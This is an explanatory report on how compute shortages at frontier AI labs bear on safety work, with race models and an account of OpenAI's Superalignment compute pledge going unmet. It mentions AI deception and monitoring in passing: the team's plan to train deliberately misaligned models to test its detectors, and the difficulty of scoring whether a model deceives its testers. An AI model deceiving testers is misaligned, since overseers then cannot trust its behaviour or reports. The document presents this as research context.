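# Compute scarcity and safety work at frontier AI labs: what comes first, the launch or the safeguards

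## What AI labs use computing power for, and why it is short

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on compute, the computing power a lab has, measured by how many chips it runs and for how long. For most of 2026 they had less of it than they wanted. A lab with too few chips must choose between turning customers away, slowing its capability research (the experiments and training meant to make models more able), and putting off safety work (alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards, monitoring and security). The worry is that labs put off safety work most often, and so release models before the protections around them are ready.

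The worry that scarce compute will squeeze out safety work combines several separate claims. Safety work may get a small share of a lab's compute without that share falling. The share may also fall for reasons that have little to do with chips, such as a change of strategy. And even a severe shortage may not affect much safety work, because a good deal of it needs few chips.

### Where the chips go

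The most visible use of computing power is serving, which means running finished models to answer customers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Every token takes computation, and bigger models need more of it per token. Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to 100 times the compute.

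Most of the rest goes to research and development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge amount of data, and a frontier run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers then train the model to be a usable assistant or agent by showing it good examples, setting it tasks and reinforcing whatever behaviour scores well. For both stages, researchers also run smaller experiments to decide which ideas to try in a large run. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than to final training runs.

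A newer use is internal agents, which are models that write the lab's own code and help run its experiments. Running them is technically the same work as serving models to customers, except that the lab is the user. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

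According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI used more of its compute for research than for serving in 2024 and split it about evenly between the two in 2025. Heim cites reports that put research at about 60%. Neither breakdown shows safety separately, because alignment experiments are counted as research and the screening of customers' requests is counted as serving. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own allocation, including safety, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

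Labs can move chips between these uses, within limits. Customer demand peaks when people are awake, while training runs around the clock, so a lab can shift work into the quieter hours. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the labs' models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may lack operational control over those chips and so be unable to reassign them to research. If a lab's total includes such chips, it overstates the computing power a safety team could ask for.

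### Which safety work needs chips

Alignment research studies how to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. It can need as much computing power as capability research, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it there requires training or probing the large model.

Safeguards are measures that limit the harm a model can do, such as access limits and misuse classifiers. A misuse classifier is a smaller model that checks requests and answers for dangerous use. It runs on customer traffic, so it needs more compute as traffic grows, and that compute comes out of serving capacity. Monitoring means checking what models and agents do while they run or soon after, and it uses compute in the same way whenever another model does the reading. Dangerous-capability tests range from one pass through a list of questions, which takes little compute,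 to hundreds of attempts by an agent at a long hacking task, which take far more.

Other safety work mainly needs people or time. Biologists and security specialists have to think of ways a model could do harm, attack it by hand, and judge whether an alarming answer would help an attacker. Outside testers need access and time. Protecting lab systems and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and intrusion takes engineers and a willingness to work more slowly. More chips would speed up little of this work, so if a lab does too little of it, haste or understaffing is a likelier explanation than a lack of compute.

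Staff and chips also limit each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labour on the same chips multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling the chips as well doubles progress. The exponents are one modelling choice, and the formula describes progress in AI software generally. But alignment research that runs on experiments presumably behaves similarly, so a lab that doubled its safety researchers without giving them more chips would get less than twice the progress.

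### From training to release

Models usually pass through the same stages before reaching customers, although labs overlap some stages and repeat others. Pretraining and later training produce a version worth using. The lab often gives this version to its own staff and systems first, a step called internal deployment. Testers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, and engineers design classifiers and access limits based on the results. The lab writes a system card, which reports the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Someone senior then approves the release, and the lab monitors the model for as long as people use it.

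A hurried launch shortens the testing window, which is the time between a model being ready to test and its release. How much that matters depends on what the lab did earlier. Long before a model exists, staff can write threat scenarios, build the tests, harden the systems that will hold the weights, and train classifiers against an older model. They can also test unfinished versions during training. But later training can change a model's behaviour, so results from an earlier version are only indirect evidence about the one customers will get, and the last check has to come late. The final tests, the tuning of classifiers and much of the writing-up therefore all have to be done in the testing window.

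Monitoring and security have to be ready when staff start using a model, because an agent with access to a lab's code and clusters can do damage before any customer sees it. Postponing the public launch does not give the lab more time to prepare these safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called more broadly for pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up.

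### Why supply is short

Physical limits have constrained the growth of frontier compute more than money has. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic's expansion, Hutcheson (2026) judged financing unlikely to be the immediate limit.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and customers still wanted more. Heim says TSMC is cautious because a factory without committed customers, running below 80% of capacity, could bankrupt it. Memory makers are short of specialised factory space. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, was indicating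 that production could fall about $100 billion short of what customers need in 2027.

Finished chips then need a building with power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke in October 2025 of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The investor Tunguz collected this remark and similar ones from other chief executives. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. Many operators want gas turbines to supply the electricity, but after a decade of flat demand, turbine makers cannot quickly multiply their output.

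Labs must also commit to buying computing power long before they know how much they will need. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and the labs rent much of theirs from companies in that group. *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus showed commitments that could reach $750 billion in the coming years, including $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. A lab may go out of business if it orders too much, but it can't quickly get more if it orders too little. In the spring of 2026, people at several labs told Albergotti that they feared they had ordered too little (*The compute bottleneck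 could be good for tech innovation*, 2026).

Specialists are scarce too. To recruit top researchers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered them enormous pay and hand-delivered soup to them. Even at such salaries, people cost the labs far less than chips. Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson estimated in February 2026 that compute made up 54% to 62% of costs at three AI companies, and staff less than 25%. Someone who can run a large training experiment is useful both to safety teams and to the rest of the lab, so safety teams have to compete for people as well as chips.

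### How much compute the labs have

Labs use different kinds of chips, so Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. Its estimates for December 2025 combine the computing power used for research, training and serving models to users.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
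| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported because only OpenAI has disclosed its electrical capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The range for DeepMind is wide because outsiders can only guess how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

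Although these numbers are large, the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The labs' shortage is therefore partly a matter of price and timing, since they can outbid other users once contracts expire and new sites open. They have been doing so, and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled.

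Spending data gives a more recent view. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, however. The hourly price of a GPU, the standard type of AI chip, rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, so some of the increase went to higher prices, while newer chips do more work per dollar.

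Demand grew faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly 10x a year and the world's capacity to produce them 3.4x. The demand figure relies on rough proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* later found that capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6x, against 2.6x for raw compute. The 4.6x figure is higher than Epoch AI's supply estimate but still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

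### What customers saw

In late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began hitting their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and stopped some third-party tools from drawing on flat-rate plans. Heim explained that a flat monthly price works when heavy users cost little more to serve than light ones, which is not true of AI. A provider can then raise prices or ration use, and he thought the companies preferred to ration.

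According to Albergotti, OpenAI shut down Sora, its video-generation platform, to move the compute elsewhere at a time when its coding assistant Codex had reached four million developers a week. Later in 2026 it also froze new sign-ups for its ChatGPT Pro plan. The visible cuts in these episodes were to products or customers' allowances. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a postponed alignment experiment, so the pattern is weak evidence that safety work was spared.

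### Whether the shortage had eased by December 2026

Chips had become somewhat easier to rent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compiles rental prices from surveys of cloud companies and buyers and checks them against transactions, some of which it helps to arrange, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*. Its rental price for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contract types, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese financial report *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the drop to new supply rather than weaker demand. For most of the year, labs and cloud giants had reserved nearly all new chips under contracts of up to five years, and leases of under three years had become almost unavailable. By early December, a buyer could book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027.

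SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI lab and rents out data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic, its largest tenant, reportedly would not renew a lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. This more plausibly reflects a swap of old chips for new ones than a glut, since spending is growing at 4x a year and the batch is small. An H200 has about the computing power of an H100, so the batch equals some 4% of Anthropic's estimated total a year earlier. Anthropic executives told analysts that the SpaceX agreement would not run past the middle of 2027, while Musk insists that the company wants to rent far more, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026).

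Other signs point to continued scarcity. Rents for Nvidia's B200 were still 48% higher than in late August, even after falling in the autumn. Musk says that prices are dropping only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast networks, and that large, tightly linked clusters are still getting more expensive. He rents out computing capacity, so he has an interest in saying this, but his account fits the rest of the evidence. It suggests that the shortage had eased for small renters but barely for anyone training a frontier model. Many safety experiments fit on a small cluster, so by December the chips they need were easier to rent than the chips for a large training run. Musk's own company was still short of chips. It was looking for GB300s that were already running to serve customers of its Grok model, so that it could use all its unrented capacity at Colossus 2, its newest large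 data centre, for training.

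## Why a shortage could put launches ahead of safety work

The argument is that a lab short of chips can give more compute to one use only by taking it from another. A launch brings in revenue, which pays for more compute, and a lab that delays its launch loses customers to rivals that went ahead. Safety work offers the lab less in return, because the benefits are shared with everyone else and nobody sees the accidents it prevents. So when managers have to cut something, they cut safety work or leave it until after the launch.

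### How well the premises hold up

Anthropic told investors in a filing that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). It also warned in the filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure might suit it poorly if its needs change, so the pool is less fungible than described. Competition for the pool also need not delay safety work that mainly takes people and time.

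In the short run, a successful launch makes the compute shortage worse. A popular model needs serving capacity from its first day, but labs sign for capacity years ahead, so the chips bought with its revenue come later. Revenue has also covered only part of labs' costs. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI companies' spending cites an "optimistic" Anthropic projection for 2025 of $4.5 billion in revenue and $5.2 billion in losses before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which means revenue would cover less than half of costs. Launches still help a lab get compute because investors care about growth. But that help depends partly on expectations about the next few years, which delaying one launch by a month would not obviously change.

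Rivals clearly influence what labs do. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from other planned products. It is much less clear how much a lab loses by launching a month late. In the race model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the market by about 1.08. That number is the value at which the model's three labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research, not something Gan measured.

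A lab probably also loses less by delaying a launch during a shortage. If every lab is rationing use, a rival can't take on all the customers disappointed by the delay.

The fear of falling behind may matter more than the actual cost. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Appetite for risk alone did not explain who chose the unsafe option. Participants tended to stick with their early choices, and they also reacted to what their opponent did and to the prospect of losing the lead. Unlike labs, they had no customers, regulators or security team, so the experiment is better evidence of what motivates unsafe choices than of how often labs make them.

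Only some safety work has benefits that everyone shares. Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data or delete their files, and a lab that causes an incident bears much of the harm itself, through lost customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the term "safety tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. It argues that the tax may be small or nonexistent where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. Dario Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety, relies on a similar incentive.

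Other labs and the public get most of the benefit from alignment research for future models and from tests for rare, catastrophic behaviour. Customers can't tell whether a model went through six weeks of such tests or two. If a shortage does reduce safety work, it will probably reduce these kinds first and reliability work last.

### An illustration with 100 units of compute

Even if every premise holds, safety work need not suffer more than capability research does. Some invented numbers show why. A lab has C units of compute, owes D of them to customers, and splits the rest between capability research and safety work. If safety gets s units, capability research gets C − D − s. Suppose the lab chooses s to maximise

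9 ln(C − D − s) + ln(s)

The logarithms mean that every doubling of a budget is worth the same to the lab, however large the budget already is. The 9 means that the lab values a doubling of capability research nine times as highly as a doubling of safety compute. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing:

9/(C − D − s) = 1/s, so s = (C − D)/10

If a lab has 100 units of compute and has committed none to customers, safety gets 10 units and capability research gets 90. If customers take 60 units, safety gets 4 and capability research gets 36. Both have lost 60% of their compute, and the ratio between them is still one to nine.

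Safety's share of the lab's total compute has dropped from 10% to 4%, although the lab's priorities haven't changed. If the lab then grew to 250 units and owed 150 of them to customers, safety would have 10 units again, but its share would still be 4%. So a falling share of total compute is poor evidence that a lab cares less about safety, or even that its safety teams have fewer chips. The ratio of compute for safety research to compute for capability research is more informative.

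That ratio falls only if something besides the shortage changes. Rivals' launches might lead the lab to value capability research 19 times as highly as safety instead of nine times, which would halve safety's share at any level of scarcity. Anthropic expects the measurements it published, including compute allocation, to shift if labs coordinated on pacing, which hints that competition affects such choices. It doesn't say in which direction they would shift.

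A lab might also need a minimum amount of compute for capability research to keep up with rivals. Suppose a training run with fewer than 30 units can't produce a competitive model, so only compute beyond the first 30 counts. The first term becomes 9 ln(C − D − s − 30). Now a shortage does hit safety harder, because the lab has to set aside those 30 units before it divides the rest.

Safety work can also have a minimum. If the lab can't release a model without 3 units' worth of tests and classifiers, ln(s) becomes ln(s − 3), and s = (C − D + 27)/10. The table gives the split in each version.

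| Version | Safety / capability research, D = 0 | Safety / capability research, D = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 10 / 90 | 4 / 36 |
| Capability research weighted 19 to 1 | 5 / 95 | 2 / 38 |
| Capability research needs at least 30 units | 7 / 93 | 1 / 39 |
| Safety needs at least 3 units | 12.7 / 87.3 | 6.7 / 33.3 |

With the safety minimum, safety's share of the research pool rises from about 13% to 17% as the pool shrinks. A law, a lab's own policy or a large customer's contract could set such a minimum. It would protect the tests and safeguards the rule names, but open-ended alignment research would still have to compete for the rest.

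The logarithms guarantee that the cuts in the original version are proportional, and a lab with different preferences might not cut evenly. But the example still shows that a compute shortage does not by itself mean that safety loses out to capability research.

### When the launch date holds

Even if a lab doesn't cut the compute budget for safety work, a shortage can leave too little time to use it. Suppose a lab plans twelve weeks of training followed by six weeks of testing, but gets only three quarters of the chips it expected. Training then takes sixteen weeks, and if the launch date doesn't move, only two weeks are left for testing.

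More chips would make up for some of the lost time. To run the same automated tests in two weeks instead of six, the safety team would need three times as many chips at once, just when the lab is setting chips aside to serve the new model. Extra chips would do little to speed up manual testing, in which people attack the model, work out why a classifier failed, fix it and attack again, because each step depends on the one before.

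A bug in the training code could cause the same four-week overrun at a lab with plenty of chips. So a short testing window is good evidence that the lab protected its launch date, but much weaker evidence that it lacked compute. Blaming the shortage would require knowing why training ran late, or why managers thought the date couldn't move.

Scarcity can also give testers more time before launch. A lab without enough chips to serve a finished model has to launch it late or offer it to few customers. If serving capacity arrives five weeks after the planned launch, testers have seven weeks instead of two. A small first release exposes fewer people to whatever the tests missed. But neither a delay nor a small release helps with the risks of internal deployment.

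### How AI labour makes chips more valuable

By late 2026 AI agents were doing so much of the labs' research work that they were changing what a chip was worth. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The marginal product of compute, meaning the extra progress from a little more of it, is

0.45 × (labour/compute)^0.55

Doubling labour multiplies the research gain from an extra chip by 2^0.55, an increase of about 46%. A lab that had balanced its chips well between research and customers now has reason to move some from customers to research. If each extra chip costs the same, the lab will keep moving them until its research compute has also doubled.

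*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* uses a broader family of formulas, in which a number σ measures how easily labour can replace research compute. Greenblatt's formula is a middle case, with σ = 1. If σ is lower, researchers can't do much with their ideas until they get more chips to test them, so extra labour raises the value of chips further. If σ is high, AI labour can largely replace experiments, so extra labour raises the value of chips less.

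How far this has gone at Anthropic is disputed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4x if other labs' models are included in the comparison.

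METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli replied that research compute might account for it, because it also includes experiments, synthetic data and models that a lab never releases, as Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, 55% of the extra progress comes from labour and 45% from compute under Greenblatt's exponents. AI would then account for 44 percentage points of METR's 80%, and compute for 36.

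Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic could add research chips without their cost rising. That is doubtful in a shortage, because the chips have to come from customers or training runs, and each one is harder to give up than the last. A rising cost would have stopped the expansion sooner and left more of the credit with AI. But to restore METR's figure, the cost would have to rise very steeply. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, estimates about 2.5x for each doubling of research compute, and working through the formula gives nearly the same number.

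Outsiders can't settle the matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Any shortage of research compute would presumably show up there.

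If METR is roughly right, the pull on chips is far stronger than 46%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from the doubled pace. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast for software alone to double the overall pace. In Cotra's version of the formula, labour and experiment compute contribute about equally to algorithmic progress, so labour must rise by the square of that speedup, which is four- to ninefold. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra's guess for the present uplift is about tenfold.

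A tenfold rise in labour with the same chips would multiply the marginal product of compute by 10^0.55, or about 3.5. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. If Tadepalli is right that research compute grew too, Anthropic needed less extra labour to reach the same pace. In Redwood Research's earlier *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even a fourfold speed-up of everything Anthropic's staff do was very unlikely.

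Cheap AI labour also makes alignment experiments more worth running, so in principle safety teams gain as strong a claim to the chips as other teams. That claim weakens if agents are better at capability research than at safety research, which seems likely. An agent trying to raise a benchmark score can see at once whether its idea worked, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with similarly clear answers. It is much harder to score whether a model is deceiving its testers. If so, the pressure on safety compute would grow as agents improve, even if the supply of chips kept up with customers' demand.

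### Models of a race

In the 100-unit example, rivals changed the lab's priorities by assumption. Race models try to explain why they would.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

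Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

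s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, the teams choose full safety instead. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader needs only enough speed to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. With a lead of Δ it chooses s = Δ/e. In both cases s stops at 1. For μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

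| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in this model, as one would expect. More information also raises it, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on precautions that an uninformed team lacks. A high μ lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains little. With five teams at full enmity and no information, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 80% to 60%.

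This model leaves out compute. Its teams skimp on precautions because precautions slow them down, and they would do so even with unlimited compute. So competition alone may explain why a real lab rushes a launch during a shortage. The model also has a single finish line, while real labs release new AI systems every few months and lose customers when one goes badly wrong. Repeated launches give labs more reason to be careful than the model's numbers reflect.

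A newer model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), does include limited resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

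Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though each expects to lose from AGI on average. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda explained in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* similarly concludes that players deploy early no matter how large the shared disaster would be.

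A shortage would delay AGI, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, giving them all more resources can make AGI safer because they have room for both speed and safety, so a shortage would make it more dangerous. A shortage would make AGI safer if there were many firms. No one knows whether half a dozen leading labs count as few or many.

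Whether competition raises or lowers the risk depends on how one models the danger. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which all of them may perish. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes every player less reckless.

Jensen and colleagues studied the price of compute, which is how many labs experience a shortage. In their model, performance is proportional to (performance compute)^β, and safety to (safety compute)^α × performance^−θ, where θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. Doubling both budgets multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, safety improves by 19% when θ is 0.5 but gets 16% worse when θ is 1.5. Among identical competitors, higher compute prices therefore make a disaster less likely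 only if θ is greater than α/β. By this reasoning, someone who believes that models get rapidly harder to control as they improve should find a chip shortage somewhat reassuring.

In Gan's race model, racing is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, even though safety keeps its share of compute. Each lab gives safety work a fixed 5% of its compute and decides only how to divide the rest between customers and capability research, so racing takes chips from customers. Three racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outclasses human scientists in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interest. Gan also assumes that half of what safety researchers learn at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute, so halving the share slows learning by only about 15%.

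Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54% if the labs race, compared with about 4% if they coordinate. The 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, and starting from a lower figure would reduce all of these numbers. But if safety research needs time as much as compute, a lab could double its safety compute and still not be ready by the launch date.

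## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its compute to one kind of safety work. Less than a year later it closed the main team doing that work, and people who knew the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had never delivered the compute. They gave the most direct account of safety researchers at a frontier lab asking for chips and not getting them.

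### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had no way to steer or control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, because its training methods relied on people being able to judge what a model does. It set up a Superalignment team to solve the problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

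OpenAI said it would spend four years' work on this problem and give it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI already had a claim to in July 2023, which may include chips it had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to use that compute, and it published no schedule or unit of measurement.

OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". It added that the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The most natural reading is that the 20% was for aligning superintelligence, that most of it would go to the new team, and that the safety of current products had a separate budget.

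The team needed a lot of chips for its plans. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its tests caught them. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

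### How much compute that is

Many people took the promise to mean a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would own. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include future purchases. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

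A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and its fleet tripled every year, roughly as fast as the company's electrical capacity grew from 2023 to 2025. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, for comparison | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 | 400,000 | 100% |
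| 20% of the fleet as it grows | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 54,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet, every year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 fleet for three years, then 17% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The most generous reading gives 40 times as much compute as the least generous ones. Only the first of the four fits badly with OpenAI's wording, because it ignores "secured to date". On the other three, the promise shrinks to almost nothing beside the growing fleet. The same goes for OpenAI's real capacity. If the compute it had secured when it made the promise was about what it was running at the end of 2023, a fifth of that would be only about 2% of its capacity two years later. (The 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 is a different quantity.)

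Saving most of the compute for the fourth year would have made some sense, since the plan was to build the automated researcher first and then scale it up. But a team can only plan around such a schedule if it knows about it.

### The refused requests

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI, or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The agreements gave the sources good reason to stay anonymous, but readers still can't tell how much of the budget each one saw or whether any bore a grudge. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

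The sources agreed that the Superalignment team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through a regular budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Between budget rounds, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, which meant extra chips for new projects. According to the sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

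A member of the team gave TechCrunch a similar account, which OODA Loop reproduced. This person said that OpenAI had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, and that the refusals had kept the team from doing its work. The same person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

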